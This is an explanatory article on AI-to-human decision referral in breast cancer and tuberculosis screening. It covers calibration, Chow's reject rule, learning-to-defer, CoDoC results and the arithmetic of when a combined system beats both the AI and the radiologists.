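# When referring uncertain cases to humans beats AI or human review alone

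## What is decision referral, and what would count as an improvement?

In decision referral, an AI system examines every case, decides the ones it is confident about (the automated cases), and passes the rest to a human (the referred cases). People who propose such schemes want fewer mistakes than the AI or humans would make alone, or the same number of mistakes with less human work, and a scheme can achieve one of these without the other.

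Decision referral has been tested mainly in breast cancer screening, where healthy women have regular X-rays (mammograms) and almost all of the images are normal. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 99.4% of screening examinations in Norway are negative, and that Norway, like the rest of Europe, is short of radiologists to read them. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposes handing the clear cases to an AI and calls this decision referral.

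### Ten thousand mammograms

All the numbers in this example of 10,000 screening exams are invented, but they are close to the Norwegian rates that Larsen and colleagues reported (3.2% of women called back, and 6.1 cancers found at screening and 1.7 found between screenings per 1,000 exams).

In ordinary double reading, two radiologists read each exam independently, so 10,000 exams require 20,000 readings. Norwegian radiologists score each breast from 1 to 5 for suspicion, and a score of 2 or more from either radiologist sends the exam to a consensus meeting. Suppose 900 exams go to consensus and the meeting recalls 300 women, meaning they are called back for further tests. Sixty of them turn out to have cancer, and these are called screen-detected cancers. The other 240 had a false alarm. Of the 9,700 women with a normal result, 20 are diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screening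 is due. These are called interval cancers. Some were visible on the earlier images but the readers overlooked them, while others were not yet visible.

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall, here 9,680 of 9,920, or 97.6%. Both figures are slightly too high, because a woman whose cancer is found after the next screening counts as cancer-free.

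An AI can also score every exam for how suspicious it looks. Leibig and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1. The commercial system that Larsen and colleagues tested uses 1 to 10 and spreads the exams about evenly over the ten values, so its score is closer to a rank than to a probability. Roughly one in twenty of the Norwegian exams with the top score led to a cancer found at screening.

Besides a rank, a referral scheme needs the AI's confidence, meaning its estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right, and that estimate must be accurate. An AI is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the exams it calls normal with 99.9% confidence, about 999 in 1,000 should be normal. Screening requires very precise estimates. In the invented batch, 99.2% of women have no cancer, so an exam that is "99% sure to be normal" carries an above-average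 risk. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center, who led a Dutch study of such a scheme, warns in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. How a system should turn scores into referrals is a separate question, so this example assumes two cut-offs. In the batch, 6,000 exams fall below the lower one, 100 lie above the upper one, and the AI is unsure about the 3,900 in between.

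### Clearing, recalling and sorting

The most cautious form of automation is a clear-only scheme. The AI classifies the 6,000 least suspicious exams as normal, nobody looks at them again, and two radiologists read each of the other 4,000. Suppose double reading would have recalled 50 women out of those 6,000, of whom 2 had cancer. The scheme then misses those 2 cancers and spares the other 48 women a false alarm, which is a typical trade-off. In an early feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, leaving 47% of the exams unread missed 7% of the cancers, and leaving 17% unread missed 1%. A clear-only scheme can find cancers that the radiologists would have missed only if they read the remaining exams better than before.

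In a clear-and-recall scheme, the AI also acts on its confident positives. It recalls the 100 women with the highest scores, and radiologists double read the 3,900 exams in the middle. Suppose 45 of the 100 have cancer, and double reading would have found 40 of them. The scheme then finds 5 more cancers but adds 25 false alarms that the radiologists would not have raised. Verboom's team tested a scheme of this type on old exams. Leibig and colleagues proposed a similar scheme with a safety net, an alert that appears when a radiologist has judged an exam normal but the AI is confident that it is positive. In their simulation, they assumed that the radiologist accepts every alert, which is equivalent to letting the AI decide.

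A sort-only scheme leaves every decision with people. The AI might send the 1,000 most suspicious of 10,000 exams to two readers and the rest to one, which cuts the readings from 20,000 to 11,000. This is not strictly decision referral, since the AI decides no cases. It belongs here because it uses the same scores and is what health services have so far been willing to try on real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised Swedish trial in which an AI sorted exams into single and double reading and marked suspicious spots. A British trial, which is planned to enrol nearly 700,000 women, will test whether most images need only one specialist instead of two. A specialist will still see every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS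 breast screening trial*.

The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) falls between the types. As in a referral scheme, its software tagged exams it was confident were normal and ran a safety net, but radiologists still read every exam. They found 20 cancers among the exams in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal. Under a clear-only scheme, nobody would have looked at those images.

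The table below shows the results for the invented batch. For the AI-alone row, we assume the AI recalls the 300 women with the highest scores. For the two referral rows, we assume radiologists read a referred exam just as they would in the full batch.

| | Cancers found (of 80) | False alarms | Readings by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 60 | 240 | 20,000 |
| AI alone | 55 | 245 | 0 |
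| Clear-only | 58 | 192 | 8,000 |
| Clear-and-recall | 63 | 217 | 7,800 |

### What "better than both" means

Seeing where a gain could come from requires knowing how the AI and the humans do on the same exams. A joint outcome table counts the cases where both are right, only the AI is right, only the humans are right, or neither is right. The right decision is to recall a woman if she has cancer and not to recall her if she doesn't.

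| | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 9,495 | 9,540 |
| Only the AI right | 10 | 180 | 190 |
| Only the radiologists right | 15 | 185 | 200 |
| Neither right | 10 | 60 | 70 |

The radiologists were right on the exams in the first and third rows, and the AI was right on those in the first and second. A referral scheme takes each final answer from either the radiologists or the AI, so the 9,540 exams in the top row will be right and the 70 in the bottom row will be wrong whoever decides them. The choice of who decides affects the result only for the 390 exams on which they disagree.

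Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, extend this table with a third entry, whether the final decision was right, which gives eight patterns instead of four. With that third entry one can state the goal. There is complementarity when the final decisions are right more often than the AI's own answers and also more often than the humans' own answers. (Campagner and colleagues mostly call it synergy.) In Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, the same condition appears in terms of loss, a number for how bad a set of errors is:

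L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }

The version with losses is safer for screening, because a plain count of right answers gives absurd results there. In the invented batch, double reading is wrong on 260 exams and clear-and-recall on 234, but a programme that recalled nobody would be wrong on only 80. The loss therefore has to reflect how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. If a missed cancer counts as much as *w* false alarms, double reading has a loss of 20*w* + 240, the AI alone 25*w* + 245, and clear-and-recall 17*w* + 217. Clear-and-recall has the lowest loss of the three whatever the value of *w*, so it achieves complementarity. The clear-only scheme has a loss of 22*w* + 192, which is lower than that of double reading only if *w* is below 24, that is, if one would accept one more missed cancer to spare 24 women a needless recall. Most studies avoid choosing a *w* and report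 sensitivity and specificity side by side, which shows which scheme is better only when both move in the same direction.

Ferrario and colleagues point out that this test is pass-or-fail, so it doesn't measure the size of the gain or the time and effort it took. The test is also relative, so a poor AI and poor readers can pass it together. Because it averages over a whole set of cases, a scheme can pass while doing worse for some group of women, such as those with dense breasts. Nobody can check the result on the day, because the table requires knowing whether each woman had cancer, which takes about two years to learn for interval cancers.

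### Compared with whom?

The human-only baseline could be one radiologist or two with a consensus meeting, and the choice can decide whether referral counts as an improvement. A single reader is easier to outperform. Larsen and colleagues cite earlier Norwegian work in which 23% of screen-detected cancers had a positive score from only one of the two readers.

Leibig and colleagues used a single reader as the baseline. On exams from two screening sites that had played no part in training the AI, the unaided radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%, the AI alone 84.6% and 91.3%, and the simulated combination 89.8% and 94.3%. This is complementarity by the definition above, with one radiologist as the human side, but it doesn't show that the combination beats two radiologists. All the cancers in the data were screen-detected, so double reading has a sensitivity of 100%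 by construction, and the combination missed about a tenth of the cancers that the full procedure had caught. The figures exclude interval cancers. When researchers count those as misses, double reading has a much lower sensitivity, 78.6% in the Norwegian data and 73.8% in the control group of the Swedish trial. Comparing Leibig's 89.8% with these numbers can't show that the German scheme is better than double reading, because they count different sets of cancers.

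The conditions under which the humans worked matter too. According to *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI systems clearly outperformed radiologists in reader studies, where radiologists interpret a test set for research, but only roughly matched the decisions radiologists had made in real screening. Such test sets can differ greatly from ordinary practice. In the feasibility study mentioned earlier, about a quarter of the exams showed cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in a screening programme.

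A test of complementarity should compare the scheme with the AI alone as well as with the radiologists, because a scheme that beats the radiologists but loses to its own AI would do better with the humans removed. People sometimes leave out the AI alone on the ground that no clinic would let it run unsupervised, which may be reasonable when the decision is about patients.

### The same accuracy for less work

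Verboom's clear-and-recall scheme found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for standard double reading. Radiologists had 38% fewer exams to read. This would be very useful in a country short of radiologists, but it isn't complementarity, because the combination of AI and radiologists was no more accurate than radiologists alone.

Trials aimed at this kind of result usually test for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. In the Swedish trial, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial succeeded because the upper limit of that interval was below the margin of 1.20. The interval includes rates from about a third lower to 18% higher, so the trial supports the claim that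 AI was not much worse on this measure but does not establish that it was better.

Larsen and colleagues warn that the share of readings saved is not the share of work saved, because some exams take longer to read than others. Eisemann and colleagues measured a mean of 39 seconds for exams tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the others. At those speeds, clearing 6,000 of the 10,000 invented exams removes 60% of the readings but only about 47% of the reading time. The true saving could be somewhat larger, because the radiologists could see the tag and may have hurried through the exams tagged as normal.

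### When the hard cases are hard for everyone

Referral is based on the idea that people are good at what the AI finds difficult, but they may not be. For example, a radiologist can miss the same faint lesion in dense tissue that leaves the AI unsure. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto quotes Verboom as saying that the radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams where the AI was more uncertain.

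The invented batch assumes that radiologists find 75% of cancers overall but only 18 of the 29 (62%) in the 3,900 referred exams. Someone who used the overall figure to plan the scheme would expect it to find about 67 cancers, but it finds 63. Referral is still the right choice for those exams, because the AI alone would have found only 10 of the 29. Humans can do worse on referred cases than on the rest, as long as they do better on them than the AI would. If they miss the same cancers as the AI, referral takes up their time without changing anything for the patient.

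## How does the system decide which cases to hand to a person?

The batch of 10,000 mammograms had two preset cut-offs on the AI's score, and every exam that scored between them went to radiologists. The theory of where to put such cut-offs predates these AI systems. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition machine that may decline to answer, and shows how its error rate depends on how often it declines.

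### A fixed price for every referral

Chow's rule treats every referral as equally expensive. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give it in the following form. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a referral costs *c*, a number between 0 and 0.5. If the AI's most likely answer has an 85% chance of being right, deciding alone costs 0.15 errors on average, so the AI should refer the case when *c* is 0.15 or less and decide it when *c* is higher. With only two possible answers, and *p* for the probability that a woman has cancer, the rule becomes:

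- clear the exam if *p* < *c*
- refer it if *c* ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *c*
- recall the woman if *p* > 1 − *c*

When *c*, the penalty for referring a case, is 0.2, the AI refers cases with *p* between 0.2 and 0.8. When *c* is above 0.5, it refers none, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time. Outside the referral range, the exact value of *p* doesn't affect the decision. For example, when *c* is 0.2, the AI recalls the woman whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this to avoid estimating *p*. They train one classifier to judge whether *p* is above *c* and another to judge whether it is above 1 − *c*, then refer the cases judged to be above *c* but not above 1 − *c*.

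This version counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed cancer is instead as bad as *w* false alarms, the expected harm, measured in false alarms, is *wp* for clearing an exam and 1 − *p* for recalling the woman. Referral is worthwhile when both exceed *c*, so *p* must lie between *c*/*w* and 1 − *c*. If *w* is 20 and a reading counts as a tenth of a false alarm, that range is 0.5% to 90%. Its lower end is below the average cancer risk in the invented batch, which was 0.8%.

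Few health services could say what a radiologist's reading costs, but most know how many radiologists they have. Some researchers therefore fix the share of cases the AI may refer and minimise the errors on the rest. Others set a minimum accuracy for the automated cases and refer as few cases as possible, which does not necessarily lead to Chow's rule.

All of these rules need good probability estimates. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the common practice of plugging an estimate of *p* into the formula. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors, and separate cut-offs for each class can give a better one.

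Strong, Men and Noble (2025) argue in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* that the usual check on the estimates can miss the errors that matter for referral. This check, the expected calibration error, sorts cases into bins by score, measures the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of positives, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases. Suppose 95% of exams fall in the lowest of ten bins, where the gap is 0.001, and the other 5% are spread over nine bins where it is 0.2. The average is an excellent-looking 0.011, even though scores in the middle band are off by 20 percentage points. Strong and colleagues weight the bins more equally, which raises the result for this invented example to 0.062 at the setting they chose. Even the corrected figure can't be used to check a cut-off at 0.005, because the lowest bin runs from 0 to 0.1.

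### Entropy and disagreement

Many systems express uncertainty as a single number and refer the cases where it is highest. One such number is entropy, which for two possible answers is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the AI is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *p* = 0.5. An exam with a score of 0.02 has an entropy of 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.14 bits, and one with a score of 0.45 has 0.52 + 0.47 = 0.99 bits. A system that refers every exam above 0.5 bits would decide the first itself and refer the second to a person.

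When there are only two possible answers, entropy ranks cases by their distance from 0.5, so a single entropy cut-off always produces a symmetric band. This is a drawback in screening. If the score of 0.02 is a true probability, the woman has two and a half times the average risk, and the cost-based rule with *w* at 20 would refer her exam, but its low entropy marks it as nearly certain. (The Dutch scheme that Verboom's team tested also uses an entropy-based measure.) A programme can correct for the symmetry by setting separate limits for exams that look normal and exams that look suspicious.

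Another approach is to measure how much the predictions of several models differ. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a neural network that has a probability distribution over its internal weights instead of one fixed set. Drawing several sets of weights gives several predictions for the same case. Their average is used as the answer, and their spread indicates uncertainty. For example, three models might score one exam 0.44, 0.45 and 0.46 and another 0.05, 0.40 and 0.90. Both exams average 0.45, so the entropy of the average is also the same, but all three models score the first exam as borderline, while their scores for the second differ widely.

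*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the evidence fits more than one answer, from novelty, where the case is unlike the training data. Disagreement among models can help reveal novelty, but models trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. The distinction matters for referral because a radiologist has a good chance of recognising an unusual implant, for instance, but may be no better than the AI at judging a truly ambiguous shadow.

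### Why the AI's uncertainty is not enough

Chow's rule refers a case when the AI's chance of error exceeds a threshold *c*. The threshold is the same for every case, so the rule ignores how likely the human is to get that case wrong. In an invented example, the AI errs on 30% of exams with a very faint lesion and the radiologists on 40%. On exams with a scar from earlier surgery, the AI errs 10% of the time and the radiologists, who know about the operation, only 2%. With *c* at 0.2, the rule sends the faint lesions to the radiologists and leaves the scars to the AI, so each kind of exam goes to whichever reader errs more often on it.

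| Errors | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Chow's rule, *c* = 0.2 | Refer where radiologists err less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint lesions (100 exams) | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Surgical scars (100 exams) | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 42 | 50 | 32 |

Referral by the AI's uncertainty makes more mistakes here than the AI or the radiologists would make alone. The better rule compares the two sides on each case *x*:

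refer if e_human(*x*) + cost of reading < e_AI(*x*)

Here e is the expected error. For the scars, referral is still better if the burden of each reading is counted as 0.05 errors, with a total of 0.07 against 0.10 for the AI. If that burden is more than 0.08 errors, the AI should decide those exams too. The AI should decide the faint lesions even if a reading adds no burden, because the radiologists' expected error is higher than the AI's.

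*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that, if the human's time isn't counted, no rule makes fewer errors than choosing the AI or the human on each case according to which is more likely to be right. Madras and colleagues show that Chow's older approach is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same on every case. For example, a *c* of 0.2 could describe a reader who has a 15% chance of error on every case, with another 0.05 added for their time. Real readers' accuracy varies by case. Madras and colleagues give the example of an AI that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the AI should decide despite its uncertainty.

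### Learning to defer

A system that is to follow this rule has to estimate how often the human is right on cases of each kind. Madras and colleagues named their solution learning to defer, and it trains the AI on the errors of the whole system instead of its own. For each training case *i*, let *s* be 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − *s*ᵢ) · loss(AI's answer)ᵢ + *s*ᵢ · loss(human's answer)ᵢ + *s*ᵢ · γ ]

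where γ is the cost of a referral. The human's answers are fixed data, and training adjusts only the AI and the choice of *s*.

Training works by making many small changes that each lower the loss a little, and this is difficult when *s* can only jump between 0 and 1. Madras and colleagues let the network output a probability of referral during training and refer a case in use when that probability is above one half. Mozannar and Sontag instead add "refer" to the list of possible answers, as if it were another diagnosis. The network divides a total share of 1 among all the options, and for each case it pays

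−log(share of the right answer) − [human was right] · log(share of "refer")

where the bracket is 1 if the human got the case right and 0 otherwise. On cases the human got wrong, the network can lower its loss only by giving a larger share to the right answer. On cases the human got right, it also gains by giving a larger share to "refer".

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the shares for each answer and for "refer" provably settle in proportion to the probability that the answer is right and the probability that the human is right. For the faint lesions, the AI's best answer is right with probability 0.70, and the radiologists are right with probability 0.60. The answer probabilities sum to 1, so dividing both numbers by 1 + 0.60 gives shares of 0.44 for the answer and 0.38 for "refer", and the AI decides. For the scars, the shares are 0.90/1.98 = 0.45 for the answer and 0.98/1.98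 = 0.49 for "refer", so the exam goes to a radiologist.

One could also train the AI as usual, train a separate model to predict when the human is right, and compare their confidence. With unlimited data and flexible models, this leads to the same rule. Mozannar and Sontag argue for joint training because real models have limits, and an AI trained without regard to the human may use much of its capacity on cases the human handles well. In a simulation with two groups of cases, a simulated expert who was good at one group, and only simple straight-line classifiers, their method beat the separate approach by an average of 6.4 percentage points of accuracy (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). On a standard set of small photographs, with only 2,000 training images, their method reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the separate approach. With the full training set, the average advantage was about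 one point.

The best setting in the two-group simulation gave the AI no training on the answers to cases the expert got right. An AI trained this way could be useless without the expert. A hospital short of radiologists one week could not let it take over their cases, and it could hardly serve as an independent second reader.

The method also requires the human's answers on the training cases, which are often expensive to collect. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on the photographs with human labels for only 5,000 images. They trained a model to predict where people err and used its predictions to fill in the missing labels for the other 50,000. The jointly trained system was right 96.3% of the time, against 95.1% for the separately trained version and 95.2% for the simulated average annotator. The separately trained version therefore did no better than leaving every image to people. It automated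 79% of the images, while the jointly trained system automated 52%.

Double-reading programmes have an unusual advantage here because they routinely record each radiologist's opinion of each exam. Most of the early evidence for learning to defer does not involve real experts. Madras and colleagues simulated an expert by training a second classifier with extra information, then made it unreliable for one group by flipping 30% of its answers on, for instance, younger defendants in a dataset about reoffending. Their system referred fewer cases from the unreliable group, and the best versions were more accurate than both the simulated expert and an ordinary classifier. This shows that the method can work, but it is weaker evidence of how well it would work in a clinic, because randomly flipped answers in a clearly marked group are much easier to learn than a tired radiologist's scattered lapses.

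A better overall result can also hide harm to one group. Mozannar and Sontag tested referral on tweets that might be hate speech and measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. It rose to 0.45 when the system chose between the classifier and the expert by comparing confidence.

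### CoDoC: referral around a finished product

Joint training requires access to the AI's inner workings. Hospitals buy diagnostic AI as a finished product that regulators have approved in its current form, so they usually can't retrain it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents a referral rule, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), that works without changing the AI. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score from 0 to 1, the clinicians' opinion, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, but not the images. Most of the team worked at Google or DeepMind, and Google funded the study.

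1. Choose the score above which the AI, on its own, would call a case positive.
2. Sort the past cases into four groups by whether the disease was present and whether the clinicians called the case positive, and estimate how the AI's scores are distributed in each group.
3. At each score, use these distributions to calculate how much accuracy the system gains or loses by deferring. Dvijotham and colleagues call the result the advantage function.
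4. Refer new cases whose scores lie where the advantage is positive, and let the AI decide the others.

Suppose the AI would clear 1,000 exams in a range of low scores, and 4 of those women have cancer. If radiologists read these exams instead, they would find 3 of the cancers and raise 30 false alarms. Referral is then worthwhile if finding one cancer matters more than avoiding 10 false alarms. At high scores, where the AI would recall the woman, referral prevents the false alarms that radiologists would avoid but misses the cancers they would dismiss.

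The user sets the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity through a weight, λ. Users need to choose it carefully when disease is rare. The invented batch has 80 women with cancer and 9,920 without, so in a plain weighted average, giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight would make missing one cancer count as much as 124 false alarms.

Most datasets contain so few cancers that the raw advantage jumps from one score to the next. Many cut-offs then do equally well on past cases, and the data don't show which will work on new ones. CoDoC smooths the four distributions, so the advantage function crosses zero at clear points. On large datasets this made almost no difference compared with searching for the best cut-offs, as Leibig and colleagues had done, but on a small American dataset it gave better results on new cases.

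#### Breast screening

The main test included 25,856 women from two English screening centres, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC on other women, then used the radiologists' recorded decisions for every exam it referred.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
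| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

CoDoC was at least as good as both the AI and the radiologists on both measures when it used the setting for specificity and the referred exams were double read. This is complementarity against a demanding baseline, two readers with arbitration, and it took about 0.7 readings per exam instead of 2.1. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers. The reduction calculated from the specificities in the table is smaller, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%, or about 20%, and rounding can't account for the difference. That is roughly 200 fewer false positives among these women.

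The other two settings trade missed cancers against false alarms. When set for sensitivity, CoDoC found about 14 more of the 414 cancers than double reading but raised about 250 more false alarms, or 18 per extra cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as non-inferior, but their margin of 5 percentage points would have allowed over 1,200 extra false alarms. They also describe CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, with only 15% of one reader's workload. By their figures, it missed about 13 more cancers than double reading and avoided about 100 false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on *w*.

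In New York, with a different AI, CoDoC matched the single radiologist's sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, while radiologists read about half as many exams. Only about 30 exams in that test set showed cancer, so one more missed cancer would have lowered the sensitivity by over three points. The test also counted a cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days of the exam, which excluded most tumours that the radiologist overlooked. This raises the radiologists' measured sensitivity and makes it hard to judge how CoDoC would handle the cancers they miss.

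All these results come from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe the research as purely theoretical. The calculation assumes that a radiologist who receives only the referred exams would judge each one as the original reader did when most exams were normal.

#### Tuberculosis

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC chose whether to rely on radiologists or one of five commercial AI systems to decide if a person should have a genetic test of their sputum. For three of the systems, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone at similar sensitivity, which the abstract gives as 5–15% fewer false positives. It did not significantly improve on the two strongest systems.

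The team then checked whether a better rule of the same type could have helped. They allowed up to ten referral bands and tuned them on the test cases, which overstates performance and so gives an upper limit for any rule based on the score. For the two strongest systems, even this limit was very close to the performance of the AI alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before building a referral scheme, which could show that the scheme isn't worth building.

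### What the score leaves out

That upper limit applies to rules that use only the AI's score. The radiologists in Dhaka may still have been right on some X-rays that the best AI systems got wrong, but if those X-rays had the same scores as many others, no cut-off could separate them from the rest.

Suppose 200 exams have the same score and the AI errs on 20% of them. Half the women have earlier mammograms for comparison, and radiologists err on 5% of their exams. The other half are having their first screening, and radiologists err on 35% of theirs. Radiologists therefore err on 20% of all 200 exams, the same rate as the AI, so a rule that uses only the score leads to 40 errors whether it refers the exams or automates them. A rule that also used screening history would refer the exams with earlier images and automate the rest, resulting in 5 radiologist errors and 20 AI errors, or 25 in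 total.

Madras and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. Cut-offs on a finished model's score could not adapt to a simulated expert who was unreliable for one group, so they had to train a referral rule that used the details of each case. Sometimes the score reflects part of this information indirectly. CoDoC had no data on age, but it referred more exams from English women over 70, for whom the AI raised too many false alarms. For some such groups, CoDoC still had lower specificity than the radiologist alone.

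No such rule can catch a cancer to which the AI gives a very low score, because the AI can't distinguish that exam from thousands of normal ones and clears it. The link between score and error can also change when a clinic buys new scanners or serves a different population. When CoDoC's developers took an AI trained on British and American mammograms and tested it on women from a new American population, the AI's accuracy fell. After they tuned CoDoC on local cases, the combination again outperformed both the AI alone and the clinicians alone, and they report that as few as 40 local cases were enough for an improvement. The rule also doesn't account for who reads the exam, so it would send the same exams to the best and the worst readers. Even so, it improved sensitivity or specificity for every British reader whose decisions had not been used in tuning.

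### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer work on learning to defer partly studies the mathematics of the training loss. Mozannar and Sontag's guarantee covers a network that can represent any rule, which no real network can. A stronger property, realizable consistency, applies to models with limits. It requires that if some AI and referral rule within those limits would together make no errors, minimising the training loss leads to a pair that does about as well. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that the earlier losses lack this property even with a single expert, and develops guarantees of this kind for several experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) looks for alternatives to treating referral as one more possible answer.

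Other papers study settings closer to a hospital's. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) considers several experts under a limited budget, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers experts who change over time, as radiologists on a rota do. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds advice that depends on which expert receives the case. A guarantee about the loss rules out methods that would fail even with unlimited data, but it doesn't establish how many readings by real radiologists a method needs. Mozannar and Sontag's analysis suggests that learning when to defer takes more data than learning when to decline to make a prediction.

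Other research still relies on the AI's uncertainty but tries to make it more reliable. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which sets the AI's cut-offs using a separate batch of cases with known answers. This keeps the AI's error rate below a chosen limit as long as new cases come from the same source. The limit applies only to the cases the AI decides, so it doesn't show whether a human will do better on the rest.

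Strong and colleagues built a system in which a language model reads written reports of spinal scans for signs of a disorder and refers those whose estimated probability of the disorder is closest to 0.5. This rule again uses a symmetric band and ignores the human's strengths. The system's new feature is that the model also gives its best reasons for and against the diagnosis. In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who were not spinal specialists judged the 30 most uncertain reports. They answered first and saw the model's reasons only if they disagreed with its answer. If a participant and the model made the same mistake, the study moved on to the next report.

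## When does the combined system beat both the AI and the human?

Whether a referral scheme beats both the AI alone and the humans alone depends on how the two compare on the automated cases and on the referred ones. The arithmetic below assumes that people read the referred cases as well as they would in the full batch.

### Two conditions

Take 1,000 women with cancer, again invented. The AI is confident about 600 of the exams and refers the other 400.

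| | Both find the cancer | Only the AI | Only the radiologists | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated (600) | 560 | 22 | 10 | 8 |
| Referred (400) | 220 | 48 | 80 | 52 |
| All (1,000) | 780 | 70 | 90 | 60 |

The AI alone finds 780 + 70 = 850 cancers and the radiologists alone find 780 + 90 = 870. The scheme uses the AI's answers for the automated exams (582 cancers) and the radiologists' answers for the referred ones (300), so it finds 882.

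On the automated exams, the scheme and the AI give identical answers. They can differ only on the referred exams, where the scheme gains the 80 cancers that only the radiologists find and gives up the 48 that only the AI finds. Compared with the radiologists, the scheme can differ only on the automated exams. This gives two conditions:

- gain over the AI = referred cases only the human gets right − referred cases only the AI gets right = 80 − 48 = 32
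- gain over the human = automated cases only the AI gets right − automated cases only the human gets right = 22 − 10 = 12

Divided by 1,000, these are 3.2% and 1.2% of all the cancers. Both must be positive for complementarity. Cancers found by both the AI and the radiologists cancel out, so a programme can also check the conditions by comparing accuracy within each group. Here the radiologists find more of the cancers in the referred cases (75%, against 67% for the AI), and the AI finds more of those in the automated cases (97%, against 95% for the radiologists).

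The same subtraction works for healthy women. A programme should do it separately for each group, because healthy women are so numerous that a gain among them can hide a loss among women with cancer. In the batch of 10,000 exams, the clear-only scheme gives 48 fewer false alarms than double reading but misses 2 more cancers. Its pooled gain over the radiologists is 46 right answers, even though it gets 2 fewer right among women with cancer.

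Now suppose the radiologists miss 40 of the 220 referred cancers that both sides had found. The AI still finds those 40, so its total stays at 850, while the radiologists' total falls to 830. The scheme finds 842, which is still 12 more than the radiologists, so a study that compared it only with them would report a success. But the AI alone would have found 8 more cancers than the scheme, with nobody reading the referred exams. This small shift leaves the radiologists finding 65% of the referred cancers, against the AI's 67%.

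### The ceiling

An oracle, the imaginary rule that picks the right answer whenever either side has it, would miss only the 60 shared errors and find 940 cancers. No rule that chooses between the two answers can do better. Write *b* for the share of cases both get right, *a* for the share only the AI gets right and *h* for the share only the human gets right. The oracle is right on *b* + *a* + *h*, the AI on *b* + *a* and the human on *b* + *h*. The oracle therefore beats the AI by *h* and the human by *a*, and its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of these:

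oracle − better side = min(*a*, *h*)

In the original example, this is 70, the smaller of 70 and 90, which matches 940 − 870. If one side finds almost everything the other finds, even the best rule can gain almost nothing. More shared errors would also lower the ceiling.

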